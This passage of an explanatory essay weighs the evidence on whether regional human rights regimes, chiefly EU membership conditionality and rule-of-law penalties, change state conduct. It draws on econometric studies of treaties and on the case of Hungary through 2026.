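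*Two-stage differences in differences* (Gardner 2022) offers one of several remedies. To apply it to the example, we add a country C that never joins and stays at 3. The first stage estimates the normal differences between countries and between periods, using only countries that are outside the treaty at the time. The second stage subtracts these differences from the members' scores and averages what is left. This leaves gains of 1 and 4 for A and 1 for B, and their average of 2 is correct. The remedy still depends on parallel trends, and it needs countries that stay outside. Without C, no country is outside in period 3, so we cannot estimate the effect in that period.

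The damage to older research may be limited. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) cites a large reanalysis of published political science in which the newer methods rarely overturned the original conclusions. But the newer methods typically gave much less precise estimates, which can make a modest effect impossible to detect when a study covers few countries.

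When only one or a few countries join, researchers can build an artificial comparison, called a synthetic control, from a weighted average of countries that stayed out. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) used this method to study a tobacco control programme in California. Suppose a country scored 4, 4 and 5 before it joined. No single outsider had those scores, but they equal the average of two outsiders that scored 3, 3 and 4 and 5, 5 and 6 respectively. If the country then reaches 7 after joining while the average stays at 5, the estimated effect is 2.

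The method assumes that countries whose scores moved together before one of them joined the regime would have kept moving together if it had not joined, and that the regime did not affect the countries outside it. It is hard to use for a country that already outscored every outsider before joining, because no average of the outsiders' scores can be as high as its own.

### Why regional regimes are harder to study

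Regional regimes have few members, and they often join in groups. Ten countries entered the European Union on 1 May 2004, two in 2007 and one in 2013. Ten countries that join on the same day provide much less evidence than ten that join in different years, because anything else that happens to them around that date can be mistaken for an effect of joining.

When all the states in a region join a regime at once, the change in their conduct afterward is weak evidence that the regime had an effect, as a placebo test shows. Suppose one of five regions creates a human rights court, and all its states join in the same year. A researcher pretends that each of the other four regions did the same and compares the results. Even if the region with the real court improves the most, a court with no effect would rank first by chance one time in five. Having fifty countries in each region doesn't help much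 if conduct tends to change together within a region.

States also join several bodies at about the same time. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia entered the European Union within five weeks of joining NATO. In *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) show that including both memberships in one regression may not separate their effects, since the estimate for each can pick up the effect of the other. The effects are a little easier to separate for Bulgaria and Romania, which joined NATO in 2004 and the Union in 2007, but both were already preparing for the Union in 2004. European states also belong to most UN human rights treaties, so a study of their regional court can estimate only what the court adds to those treaties, not what it would achieve in their place.

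The estimate also depends on which non-members researchers use for comparison. After communism collapsed in central and eastern Europe, governments there held free elections, released political prisoners and applied to join western organisations. If researchers compare these states with states in Asia or Latin America, they will attribute some effects of the collapse to membership. Comparing them with neighbours that did not join removes the shared trend but can bias the estimate in other ways. The effect of membership will look too small if the neighbours are already reforming in the hope of joining later, and too large if they are the worst-governed states, with no hope of joining. If the whole region joins at once, no neighbours remain to compare.

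The hardest problem is that candidates reform before they join, often because they have to. Suppose a candidate and an outsider both score 3 when membership talks begin. The candidate rises to 6 just before it joins and to 6.5 over an equally long period afterwards, while the outsider stays at 3. If the talks caused the whole improvement, the regime's effect is 3.5 points. Difference-in-differences measured from the date of accession gives only 0.5. Subtracting the candidate's earlier trend, which was the right correction in the first example, gives 0.5 − 3 = −2.5.

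Fast improvement before entry can mean that the regime selected a country that was already reforming or that the prospect of membership led it to reform, and the scores look the same either way. Measuring from the start of membership talks would count the early reforms but reintroduce the selection effect, because governments that apply often already want reform.

More detailed evidence can help separate the two. Researchers can check whether a government adopted the specific laws the organisation demanded, whether it did so shortly before a decision on its application, and whether reform stopped when membership became less likely. A law that a government had opposed for years and passed just before such a decision is better evidence of outside influence than a rise in the government's average score.

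## Cross-country studies of human rights treaties

Political scientists have tested human rights treaties mainly by giving every country a score for each year and checking whether the scores improve after ratification. Neumayer (2005), in *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?*, knew of only three earlier studies of this kind, none of which found that treaties generally helped.

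In 1999 Linda Camp Keith examined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those rights. Members had better records than non-members on average, but she found no significant difference between members' records in the two years before ratification and afterwards. She also found no effect in a regression with control variables.

Oona Hathaway's 2002 study was much broader, covering areas including genocide, torture, fair trials and civil liberties under both UN and regional treaties. She found no systematic improvement after ratification, and in some cases ratifying countries had worse records than she would have expected without ratification. Regional treaties did no better. According to Hafner-Burton's summary, Hathaway concluded that they were more likely to worsen human rights practices than to improve them, and members of the American torture convention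 committed more violations than non-members. Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying is an easy way to express support for human rights. It can relieve the pressure on a government to change, and weak monitoring allows the government to carry on as before.

There are reasons to doubt that treaties do harm. Hathaway allowed for a steady worldwide trend, but Neumayer points out that the technique she used to compare each country with itself over time gives biased estimates. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) studied six UN treaties and also found that repression was worse the longer a country had belonged to the Covenant or the UN Convention against Torture. That result seemed to lose its statistical significance once they allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

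### Democracy and civil society

Neumayer suspected that the average hid large differences between countries. He used a scale on which coders rate each country from 1 to 5 after reading Amnesty International's annual report. A country scores 1 if the rule of law is secure and torture is rare, and 5 if terror reaches the whole population. For the UN Convention against Torture he had 1,887 country-years up to 2001. He compared each country with itself and removed worldwide changes from year to year. For a country whose citizens take no part in international non-governmental organisations (NGOs), his estimate of the immediate effect of ratifying is

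change in score = 0.198 − 0.016 × *D*,

where *D* is a democracy score from 0 to 20 and a negative result means less abuse. A pure dictatorship gets worse by a fifth of a point. The effect disappears at a democracy score of about 12, and a full democracy improves by about an eighth of a point. Some of each year's change carries over into the next, so the full democracy would eventually gain about a sixth of a point. Participation in international NGOs, which Neumayer used as a measure of civil society, makes the effect more favourable.

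These effects are small on a five-point scale. Governments that let the UN committee hear complaints from individuals or other states showed much the same pattern.

Neumayer also tested five regional conventions, using only countries from each convention's region. He compared each country with itself over time, and the table gives his results for freedom from killing, torture and political imprisonment.

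| Convention | Estimated effect of ratifying |
|---|---|
| UN Convention against Torture | Worse in dictatorships without civil society, better as democracy and civil society strengthen |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Weak sign of harm where civil society is absent, better as it strengthens |
| European convention on preventing torture | None |
| Inter-American torture convention | Better, especially with strong civil society, but the benefit shrinks as democracy strengthens |
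| American Convention on Human Rights | None |
| African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights | Better as civil society strengthens |

Regional conventions have no clear advantage in Neumayer's results. The estimates for Europe and the Americas are shaky because they rest on only 304 to 425 country-years each, and the method needs many countries to be reliable. The results for the European Convention on Human Rights changed with the statistical technique and with the rights he measured. Most of western Europe had ratified it before these scores begin in 1980, so the estimate depends heavily on the states that joined later, many of them after communism collapsed. Neumayer also did not compare members of a regional convention with countries elsewhere that had only the UN one, so his study does not show which kind of regime has more effect.

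Simmons (2009) found a somewhat different pattern. About fifty partly democratic countries in her study were more likely to improve religious freedom and fair trials after they ratified the Covenant. Dictatorships and settled democracies showed no such effect, and some settled democracies got worse. The UN Convention against Torture was associated with less torture only in partly democratic countries with reasonably independent courts. The UN convention on women's rights was associated with the largest gains in girls' education in partly democratic countries and in those with secular government and a strong rule of law.

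Neumayer and Simmons agree about the effect of treaties in dictatorships but not in settled democracies. Part of the disagreement may arise because, in Neumayer's model, the effect of treaties can only change in a straight line as the level of democracy rises. If treaties help most in partly democratic states, that line can still slope upwards and make full democracies appear to benefit most.

Yonatan Lupu found in 2011 that respect for free speech, association and religion improved somewhat after countries joined the Covenant, but that torture, killing, disappearances and political imprisonment did not change. He thinks this is because some abuses are harder to prove in national courts. A newspaper can easily prove that the government banned it, but a torture victim may have no witnesses except the torturers. If he is right, national courts are least effective at enforcing treaties against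 the abuses that both torture conventions are meant to stop.

Strong courts may also discourage governments from joining a treaty. Emilia Powell and Jeffrey Staton (2009) concluded that governments feel obliged to obey the UN Convention against Torture only where national courts can enforce it. They also concluded that leaders in those countries hesitate to join because they might face prosecution. Courtenay Conrad (2011) found that dictatorships with ineffective courts joined readily and continued to torture.

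Studies using matching have not produced more favourable results. Daniel Hill's 2010 results varied by convention. Heather Smith-Cannoy (2012) found worse conduct over time in countries that had joined the Covenant and especially in those that had joined the UN Convention against Torture. Hafner-Burton's review found no clear or convincing evidence that human rights regimes improve the conduct of dictatorships.

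Western Europe has the elected governments, active NGOs and independent courts that seem to make any human rights treaty work better. Comparing the European Convention's effect on its members with a UN treaty's average effect worldwide could therefore make the Convention look more effective, even if both would work equally well in the same country.

### Are the monitors getting stricter?

Most of the scores in these studies come from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. On average, those scores barely changed in 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that governments did improve, but the scores didn't show it because the reports' writers looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse.

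The torture section of the State Department's report on Guatemala had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. Coders recorded frequent torture in 1981, some torture in 1991 and frequent torture again in 2001. Torture in Guatemala may have increased in the 1990s, or the longer report may have described more of the torture that was occurring. Legal standards for what counts as torture also rose. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously treated as the lesser offence of inhuman and degrading treatment.

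Fariss built a latent-variable model, which estimates something that nobody can observe directly from several imperfect measures of it. Here the hidden quantity is a government's true respect for freedom from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, *θ*. The model combines 13 measures covering 1949 to 2010. For each one, the probability that a country receives a score of *k* or lower in year *t* is

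*P*(score ≤ *k*) = *F*(*α* − *βθ*).

The function *F* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. *β* measures how closely the score follows true conduct, and *α* is a threshold that rises as the monitors become stricter. If *β* is 1 and a government's *θ* stays at 0, raising the threshold for "frequent torture" from −1 to 1 increases the chance that coders record frequent torture from 27 to 73 per cent, even though the police behave as before.

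If every threshold could vary freely, Fariss could not tell stricter monitors from more brutal governments. He therefore let the thresholds vary from year to year only for the eight measures that coders take from human rights reports. He held them constant for five records of genocide, mass killing and political executions. These events are hard to miss, and researchers revise these records as new evidence emerges, whereas Amnesty does not revise its old annual reports. He also assumed that each country's conduct in one year is close to its conduct the year before.

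With moving thresholds, average respect for these rights falls until the late 1970s and then rises. This version also fits the data better than one with constant thresholds, scoring 53,706 against 55,027 on a standard measure where lower is better and a difference of 10 is substantial. The thresholds for political imprisonment hardly moved. Fariss finds this encouraging because Amnesty began as a campaign for political prisoners and had documented them consistently from the start.

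The weak point is that the five fixed records mostly concern mass killing. If governments gave up massacres but tortured more people, the model could treat the decline in massacres as a general improvement and the extra reports of torture as stricter monitoring. Governments do sometimes replace one abuse with another. Neumayer repeats an example from Goodman and Jinks about Latin America in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when torture and political imprisonment declined while disappearances increased. Fariss reports that his main result holds in versions of the model that let the different abuses in a country depend on one another more directly, which partly answers this concern.

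David Cingranelli, who helped create the scale from 0 to 8, and Mikhail Filippov published a critique in 2018. According to Fariss's reply, they argued that human rights were not improving and that the monitors' standard was not changing. Fariss answered that they had offered little evidence for either claim. A consistent count of torture that did not depend on the annual reports would help settle the dispute, but it would be hard to obtain because torturers have strong reasons to prevent it.

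The dispute affects estimates of treaty effects because more and more countries had ratified the UN Convention against Torture by the time the reports became stricter, so a harmless treaty would appear to make governments worse. Fariss ran the same regression with scores from each model, controlling for democracy, income, population and the previous year's conduct. He found that countries that had ratified the convention behaved worse according to the model with constant thresholds, but better according to the one with moving thresholds. The difference between the two estimates is significant (*p* < 0.004), but the positive estimate alone falls short of the usual 5 per cent standard (*p* < 0.098).

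Fariss says these regressions are not designed to show cause and effect. Governments that already respect rights may be more likely to ratify. His work is good evidence against the claim that the convention made torture worse, but much weaker evidence that it reduced torture. His *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) again found that stricter reporting had concealed real improvements. This also explains Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's result, because controlling for the year removes much of the effect of stricter monitors.

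Neumayer's findings are less exposed to this problem because he controlled for the year throughout. Fariss considers the scores useful for comparing countries within a single year. That helps in comparing regional and universal regimes, but only if the monitors treat members of both alike. Goodman and Jinks suggested that a country that ratifies may come under closer scrutiny, which brings more of its abuses to light. If so, a regime with strong monitoring could look less effective because it uncovers more abuses. Hathaway, by contrast, had the impression that the State Department went easier on countries just after they ratified. Neumayer's results hardly changed when he dropped the year of ratification and the two years after it, but the effect of a regional court that uncovers abuses for decades would need a different test.

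### The UN, regional and EU systems compared

Hug and Wegmann compared the systems directly in a 2013 working paper, using the scale from 0 to 8 and 2,270 country-years from 156 countries between 1990 and 2008. They sorted the countries into three groups. The first had joined only the UN Convention against Torture. The second consisted of countries outside the European Union that had joined either the European convention on preventing torture, whose committee can visit a member at short notice, or its Inter-American counterpart. The third consisted of EU members, which also belong to the Council of Europe and so answer to both the Strasbourg court and the Union's own court, which can fine them.

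Earlier researchers had usually estimated one effect for all countries. This is a poor assumption on a scale with a top and a bottom, because a country that already scores 8, the maximum, cannot improve. Hug and Wegmann used a Markov transition model, which estimates the chance of moving from one score to another within a year, given the starting score. For example, of every 100 democracies scoring 5, 20 might rise the next year, 60 stay where they are and 20 fall. If joining a regime changes these numbers to 35, 55 and 10, it has helped the countries that start at 5. The same regime may do nothing for countries that start at 1 or 7, and the model can capture that difference.

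Democracies that joined only the UN convention were slightly less likely to get worse, unless they already had very good records, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The European and American group showed no significant change either, and the direction of the estimates was inconsistent. Only the EU group improved significantly. A country with a score of 5 or 6 was more likely to improve and less likely to decline if it joined both the UN convention and the EU. Membership made hardly any difference for countries with a score of 7 or 8. No EU member had a very low score, so the study provides no evidence of how membership would affect a government that tortures routinely.

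Their coefficients also give an idea of the size of the EU effect. For a country in the other European and American group with a 50 per cent chance of reaching a given higher score next year, the table shows what that chance would be if the country belonged to the EU instead.

| Score this year | Main model | With country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 47% |
| 6 | 82% | 63% |
| 7 | 54% | 36% |
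| 8 (chance of staying at 8) | 55% | 28% |

In the main model, EU membership makes a large difference to countries that start at 5 or 6. With fixed effects, the advantage disappears at 5 and shrinks greatly at 6. None of the EU coefficients behind the right-hand column is statistically significant, so its low figures for scores of 7 and 8 are not evidence that the EU does harm. Hug and Wegmann acknowledge that the EU effect is "much reduced" and suggest this is because the EU has admitted only countries that meet its human rights standards since the eastern enlargement of 2004. Its members may therefore have had better records for reasons other than membership.

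The study does not model which countries get into the European Union, the selection that matters most here. It does correct for selection into the UN Convention against Torture, using ratification by neighbouring countries as the instrument, and this left the results almost unchanged. The control for wealth also looks faulty. The working paper's summary table gives a maximum income per head of 8,726 dollars in a sample that includes Switzerland and the United States, which cannot be right. EU members are mostly rich, so some of their advantage in the main model may come from wealth.

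The fixed-effects estimate has problems that could hide a real effect. Fourteen countries in the sample joined the Union during the period, but nine of them joined in 2004, which leaves about four years to see any change in those countries. The model also does not control for year. If monitors were becoming stricter, as Fariss argues, a country would tend to score worse after it joined than before, even if its police behaved the same. Stricter monitoring might also explain another of the study's results. In the European and American group, most countries' chances of a good score declined slightly in the years after ratification, and only those starting from the worst possible score improved.

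Hug and Wegmann's 2016 published version kept the general conclusion that a country's earlier record and the strength of the compliance system both matter. This gives some support to the view that strong regimes work better, but not to the view that regional ones do. Most of the countries in their European and American group belonged to regional regimes with courts, and they showed no significant gain. This does not show that the Strasbourg court is ineffective, because the group also includes members of the weaker American system, where individuals cannot take a case to the court themselves. But the Strasbourg court cannot explain why only the EU group improved, because the EU members' European neighbours have the same court. The EU's fines, its money and market, or its choice of members might explain the difference.

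The estimate may also miss much of the Union's influence, because Hug and Wegmann count a country as part of the EU system only from the year it joins. Their model therefore does not attribute to the Union any reforms that Poland or Romania made in the 1990s to gain admission.

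## What happens when membership depends on reform

The European Union makes its heaviest demands on governments that have not yet joined. A candidate must change its laws to get in, and the existing members can keep it waiting for years if it doesn't. A treaty open to every state can't apply this pressure, because a government can join by ratifying it. If state conduct changes because membership is conditional, much of the Union's influence falls in the years before accession, years that Hug and Wegmann did not credit to the Union.

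### How a country joins

At a 1993 summit in Copenhagen, the Union's leaders agreed to admit the countries of central and eastern Europe once they met certain criteria. A candidate must have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and respect for minorities. It also needs a working market economy and the ability to apply the Union's whole body of law.

All member governments must agree to make an applicant country a candidate, and must agree again to open negotiations. Negotiations now cover six clusters of subjects. Ukraine and Moldova became candidates in June 2022, formally began negotiations in June 2024 and had opened four clusters by November 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Ultimele două clustere de negocieri pentru aderarea Ucrainei și Republicii Moldova, deschise*. One of the four, "fundamentals", covers the rule of law, democratic institutions,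 fundamental rights and public administration. TVP World's *Ukraine opens first EU accession talks as Hungary drops veto* reports that all 27 members had to endorse opening it.

The European Commission, the Union's executive, reports on each candidate's progress every year. Its early demands were vague. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, dates the first detailed expectations for each country to 1996, when the Commission began preparing its first progress reports. After Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia joined, the Union also made general use of benchmarks, specific targets that a candidate must meet before negotiators close a subject. Börzel and Schimmelfennig (2016), in *Coming Together or Drifting Apart?*, note that experts from the member states help check whether candidates have met them.

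At the end, the candidate and the members sign a treaty of accession. The member governments must approve it unanimously, the European Parliament must consent, and the candidate and every member state must ratify it.

A single government can therefore hold up a candidate at many points and use that power for its own ends. Hungary repeatedly blocked Ukraine's progress, partly over the rights of the Hungarian minority there. On 12 October 2026 Ukraine's parliament passed a law on the education rights of national minorities. On 20 November Hungary lifted its veto, and the members' ambassadors agreed to open the last two clusters. The timing suggests that Ukraine passed the law at least partly to move its application forward.

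### Minority laws in four candidate countries

Kelley studied cases of the same kind of bargaining from the 1990s. When Latvia became independent of the Soviet Union, about 700,000 of its 2.6 million people, most of them Russian speakers, had no citizenship anywhere. Estonia had up to 400,000 people in that position. Slovakia and Romania had large Hungarian minorities, and nationalist leaders in both countries won votes by stirring up hostility toward them.

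Three organisations pressed these governments to treat their minorities better: the European Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body to which all four countries already belonged. All three sent visitors, wrote letters, published reports and recommended changes to the law. The Union, and sometimes the Council of Europe, also told governments they could not join without making a particular change.

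Kelley interviewed 76 people and studied 64 cases from 1991 to 1999, each covering one issue under one government. In each case, she judged whether the resulting law met international standards and demands.

| What the organisations did | Law met the demands | Partly met them | Did not meet them | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Persuasion only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| Persuasion and conditional membership | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

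The resulting law was fully satisfactory in 8 per cent of cases where the organisations used persuasion alone, 10 per cent where they did nothing, and 74 per cent where they combined persuasion with conditions on membership. The comparison is slightly biased against persuasion, because the organisations were more likely to step in where local politicians strongly opposed a change. Kelley therefore used a regression to estimate the chance of a satisfactory law at each level of opposition.

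| Opposition at home | No involvement | Persuasion only | Persuasion and conditional membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Moderate | 3% | 23% | 93% |
| Weak | 24% | 74% | 99% |

The figures of 74 and 93 per cent are rough because each is based on five or fewer cases. But the general pattern fits both sides of the older argument about compliance. Advice may be enough when few politicians object, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, while governments seldom act without a material reason when many object, as Downs and his co-authors would expect.

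Kelley's interviews help show why. An Estonian member of parliament told her that she had changed her vote on citizenship for stateless children because of the link to EU membership. Other members openly said they supported the measure because of foreign pressure. They wanted to join the Union, though they hadn't changed their minds about citizenship.

These countries' laws did not improve steadily, which we would expect if they had passed better laws simply because they were getting used to democracy. In 1994 Slovakia allowed minorities to use their own personal and place names, but two years later it banned bilingual school certificates. In 1998 Latvia passed an education law that largely ignored detailed advice from the OSCE.

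A harder problem is that earlier persuasion may have taken effect only after the Union made membership conditional. Kelley replies that in several disputes, persuasion had failed for several periods in a row until membership was at stake. The 64 cases also contain less information than 64 unrelated ones would, because many involve the same parliament or the same dispute at different times. The organisations always used persuasion when they made membership conditional, so nobody can tell how well the condition would have worked by itself. Kelley thinks the prospect of membership gave governments the motive to act, while advice from the OSCE and the Council of Europe often shaped what they did.

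Even so, the gap between 2 cases in 25 and 14 in 19 is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that regional ties alone achieve little. European organisations did all the persuading, in person and for years, with governments that wanted to belong to Europe, yet they got little when they offered nothing in return.

Conditional membership also had limits. Kelley's data include 17 cases under Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia or Ion Iliescu in Romania, whom she describes as authoritarian leaders. Twelve of these cases ended in a law that did not meet the demands, and only three ended in a law that clearly did. She places Mečiar among the politicians who gained personally from the existing rules, even if their country would have gained from joining the Union.

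### How big the offer has to be

The Union has also offered its neighbours much less than membership. In *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007) compared these offers across 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean. They argue that free elections and independent courts reduce rulers' power, so only a large reward will make up for the loss. Rulers must also believe that they will get the reward if they reform and lose it if they don't.

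They ranked each year's best offer by size. A partnership brought minor aid, an association agreement added access to the EU market, and the largest offer was membership. They also rated how credible the offer and its conditions were. They matched each year's offer with the country's political rights score four years later, on a scale from 0 for no democracy to 6 for full democracy. The earliest of these scores are from 1992, so the fall of communism in central Europe can't by itself explain the result.

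The table gives the estimated difference in that score compared with no tangible offer. The first column of results comes from an ordinary regression with controls for income, life expectancy, trade and democratic neighbours. The second adds country fixed effects.

| Best offer from the Union | Ordinary regression | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership, no conditions | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| Partnership, low credibility | +0.9 | −0.2 |
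| Partnership, high credibility | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Association, low credibility | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Association, high credibility | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Membership, low credibility | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Membership, high credibility | +3.2 | +1.2 |

A credible offer of membership is associated with a gain of 3.2 points in the first method and 1.2 in the second. More than 60 per cent of the apparent effect therefore comes from lasting differences between countries. The Czech Republic, for example, had better prospects of democracy than Belarus regardless of what the EU offered. The remaining 1.2 points is still a large gain on a six-point scale.

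With fixed effects, the weaker offers show no consistent benefit. Some of the estimates are negative, and only those for credible association and for membership are statistically significant. Credibility matters a good deal for association agreements but adds only about 0.1 points to the effect of a membership offer, less than the theory suggests.

The estimates also include some of the influence of NATO, which was offering membership to many of the same countries on similar terms. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz did not control for it. They argue that NATO was less strict and often followed the Union's lead. This is plausible, but it leaves the Union's own share of the effect uncertain. When they measured civil liberties instead of political rights, only the credible offer of membership still had a significant effect.

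Börzel and Schimmelfennig repeated the analysis with later data and a broader measure, the World Bank's governance indicators, which cover areas such as free expression, the rule of law, corruption and the quality of public administration. Compared with a weak partnership offer, a credible offer of membership raised a country's score by about 20 per cent of the range in their sample, roughly the gap between Albania and Croatia in 2014. Smaller offers again had no systematic effect. The Union also seemed to do more for effective government than for democracy, which is less encouraging for human rights.

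Both studies have a weakness that fixed effects can't correct. Börzel and Schimmelfennig say they can't rule out that the Union offers membership only where it already expects reform. They add that their results don't show what would have happened if Ukraine or Georgia had received the same offer. They also cite research suggesting that the central European countries would have made most of their reforms anyway, and that Turkey, Ukraine and the countries of the southern Caucasus made costly reforms without a credible prospect of joining.

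In *Why No Backsliding?*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches tried to correct for this selection. They looked at yearly changes in democracy and governance in 28 formerly communist countries between 1990 and 2007. In their ordinary regressions, candidates generally improved faster than other countries with a similar history, though not always by a significant margin. When they used instruments to predict which countries would become candidates, the estimated effect of candidacy became much weaker, especially for governance, where Börzel and Schimmelfennig found the Union's effect to be strongest. Neither result settles the matter, because selection could create a false effect in the ordinary regressions and poor instruments could hide a real one.

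The evidence is better for particular laws than for democracy as a whole. Kelley could see what a government wanted, what the Union demanded and when the law changed. Researchers who use national democracy scores have to infer all this from scores that many other things also affect.

### A natural experiment with aid

Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov avoided the selection problem, though they studied aid rather than membership. The presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, passes to a different country every six months. The members set the order years in advance, so it does not depend on recent events in, say, a former Belgian or Portuguese colony.

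Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, found that a country gets considerably more EU aid if its former colonial ruler holds the presidency while the Union is preparing its budget. The rotation therefore works a little like a lottery for aid. Suppose that the winners get 20 million euros more than the losers on average, and that their human rights scores then rise by 0.1 points more. If the presidency affects human rights only through aid, the effect of aid is

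0.1 ÷ 20 million = 0.5 points per 100 million euros.

These figures are invented, but Carnegie and Marinov used the same logic and concluded that the extra aid improved both human rights and democracy, though not for long. They attribute the improvement to the conditions attached to the aid rather than to the money itself.

The weak point is the assumption that the presidency affects human rights only through aid. Although the timing of the presidency is close to random, a government that holds it might also choose to give its former colonies more diplomatic attention for those six months, which could improve human rights without any extra money.

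This finding does not necessarily contradict the two studies in which small offers had no systematic effect. Those studies mostly covered other countries, and Schimmelfennig and Scholtz used scores from four years after each offer, so they could easily have missed an improvement that faded quickly. Aid with conditions may produce modest changes that last only as long as the donor is watching.

### What lasts after entry

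The Union can reward a country with membership only once. If governments reform in order to join, some of them may undo the reforms once they no longer need them to get in.

Levitz and Pop-Eleches found little sign of backsliding in the first few years after ten formerly communist countries joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, and describe the new members as "coasting along". Their politics became less stable, and their progress slowed significantly in government effectiveness and the control of corruption. But after allowing for history and earlier progress, the researchers found that the new members were still improving faster than their formerly communist neighbours in both areas, as well as in political and civil rights and elections.

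Other ties seem to have partly replaced the prospect of membership as a reason to reform. Countries that received more EU aid tended to improve faster in democracy and government effectiveness, and those whose citizens travelled more made faster progress against corruption. In a survey of 1,200 Bulgarians in July 2008, people who had travelled or worked in the West, or whose relatives had, were less satisfied with how their government fought crime and corruption. Of all respondents, 54 per cent thought the EU had gained influence in Bulgaria since the country joined, and 8 per cent thought it had lost influence.

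Levitz and Pop-Eleches also offer a less flattering explanation, that the candidates may have had little to undo because they had not done much better than they would have anyway. Their data also end in 2007, when even the earliest of these members to join had been in the Union for less than four years.

Hungary had been one of the most democratic candidates, but Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010 and overhauled the constitution. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took office in 2015 and began to encroach on the independence of the courts and the public media. Estonia and Slovakia, however, kept the democratic gains they had made before entry. Using data up to 2012, Börzel and Schimmelfennig estimated that full members did slightly worse than countries with other incentives, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance and was not robust.

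These reversals fit the theory of conditional rewards better than the early calm did. They also limit what can be claimed for accession, because the Union examined Hungary for years and found it fit to join, yet Hungary failed the same tests once it was a member.

### Why Article 7 proved weak

The Union has a procedure for members that abandon its values. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, four-fifths of the member states can declare that a country is at clear risk of seriously breaching those values. Before the country can lose any rights, the leaders of all the other members must agree that the breach is serious and persistent. The member states can then suspend some of its rights, including its vote, by qualified majority, a weighted vote that does not require every government to agree.

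The Union has started this procedure only twice, and neither case reached sanctions, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026). The Commission opened the case against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened the one against Hungary in September 2018. Only the accused government is excluded from the unanimous vote, so Hungary and Poland could protect each other. Neither therefore had much reason to fear the penalty, although it was severe on paper.

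By November 2025, the Hungarian case had been stalled among the member governments for seven years. The Parliament voted 415 to 193 for a report urging them to move to the next stage, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κρίση Κράτους Δικαίου στην Ουγγαρία*. The Commission had found no progress on seven of the eight rule-of-law recommendations it had made to Hungary in 2024.

### Withholding money from members

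In 2020 the Union adopted a regulation that gave it a more usable penalty. Since 1 January 2021, it has been able to withhold money from a member whose breaches of the rule of law harm the EU budget or seriously threaten to. The Commission first notifies the government, which can answer and offer remedies. If the Commission isn't satisfied, it proposes a penalty, and the Council normally has a month to decide by qualified majority, so one friendly government can't block the decision. To have the penalty lifted, the member must show that it has corrected the problem, and the Council votes again.

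The regulation is narrower than Article 7 because it covers only breaches that harm or threaten the Union's finances. Rigged public contracts and prosecutors who ignore fraud clearly do, but a ban on a demonstration may be a worse breach of human rights and have no effect on the budget.

The Union first used the regulation against Hungary in December 2022. It suspended 55 per cent of commitments in three cohesion programmes, which fund development in poorer regions. It also barred new EU grants to the public interest trusts that ran many Hungarian universities, which shut those universities out of the Erasmus+ student exchange and the Horizon Europe research programme. The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* describes both measures. The Union blocked other money under separate rules, and Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés*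 (2026) gives most of the amounts.

| Money | Main reason for the block | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €6.3 billion in cohesion funds, under the 2020 regulation | Public contracts, corruption and conflicts of interest | About €2.1 billion lost for good; €4.2 billion restored in October 2026 |
| €10.2 billion in other cohesion funds | Independence of the courts | Available since December 2023 |
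| About €2.2 billion in other cohesion funds | Academic freedom | Still blocked in October 2026, with no release reported since |
| €10 billion in grants and loans from the post-pandemic recovery fund | Unmet reform targets | Commission found 126 of 127 measures fully met |

Orbán's government responded to some of this pressure by changing the rules on the courts in 2023, and the Commission made the €10.2 billion available. Members of the European Parliament condemned the Commission's decision and complained that Hungary was using its vetoes in other EU business to get around the conditions.

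Orbán gave up the money rather than make the corruption reforms. Berliner Zeitung's *Ungarn* reports that more than a billion euros expired at the end of 2024, and again at the end of 2025, because his government had not made them. He may have hoped to win a better deal later, but his government probably had a lot to lose from tighter rules on contracts and conflicts of interest if it lost €2.1 billion rather than adopt them. The same was true of Mečiar. Both cases suggest that even a large, credible penalty may fail when the reform would threaten a ruler's hold on power.

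### Hungary after Orbán

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party after 16 years in power. On 29 May Magyar and the Commission agreed on reforms that would release the money. Pala (2026), in *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*, lists the main ones. Hungary would give its Integrity Authority more power, rewrite its rules on public contracts, phase out the trusts and join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which pursues fraud against the EU budget. The government reported on 9 September that it had met the conditions under the 2020 regulation. The Commission agreed two weeks later, and the Council lifted the penalty on 13 October.

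On 20 November the Commission also cleared nearly all of the recovery money. The one incomplete measure concerned a review of how well Hungary's fiscal rules work, and the government had two more months to finish it, according to Ion (2026), in *Ungaria, la un pas să primească 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR*. Hungary lifted its veto on Ukraine's last two clusters the same day. In May Magyar had denied any connection between the money and the opening of Ukraine's first cluster. But when such decisions fall on the same day, outsiders can't easily tell what the Union is paying for.

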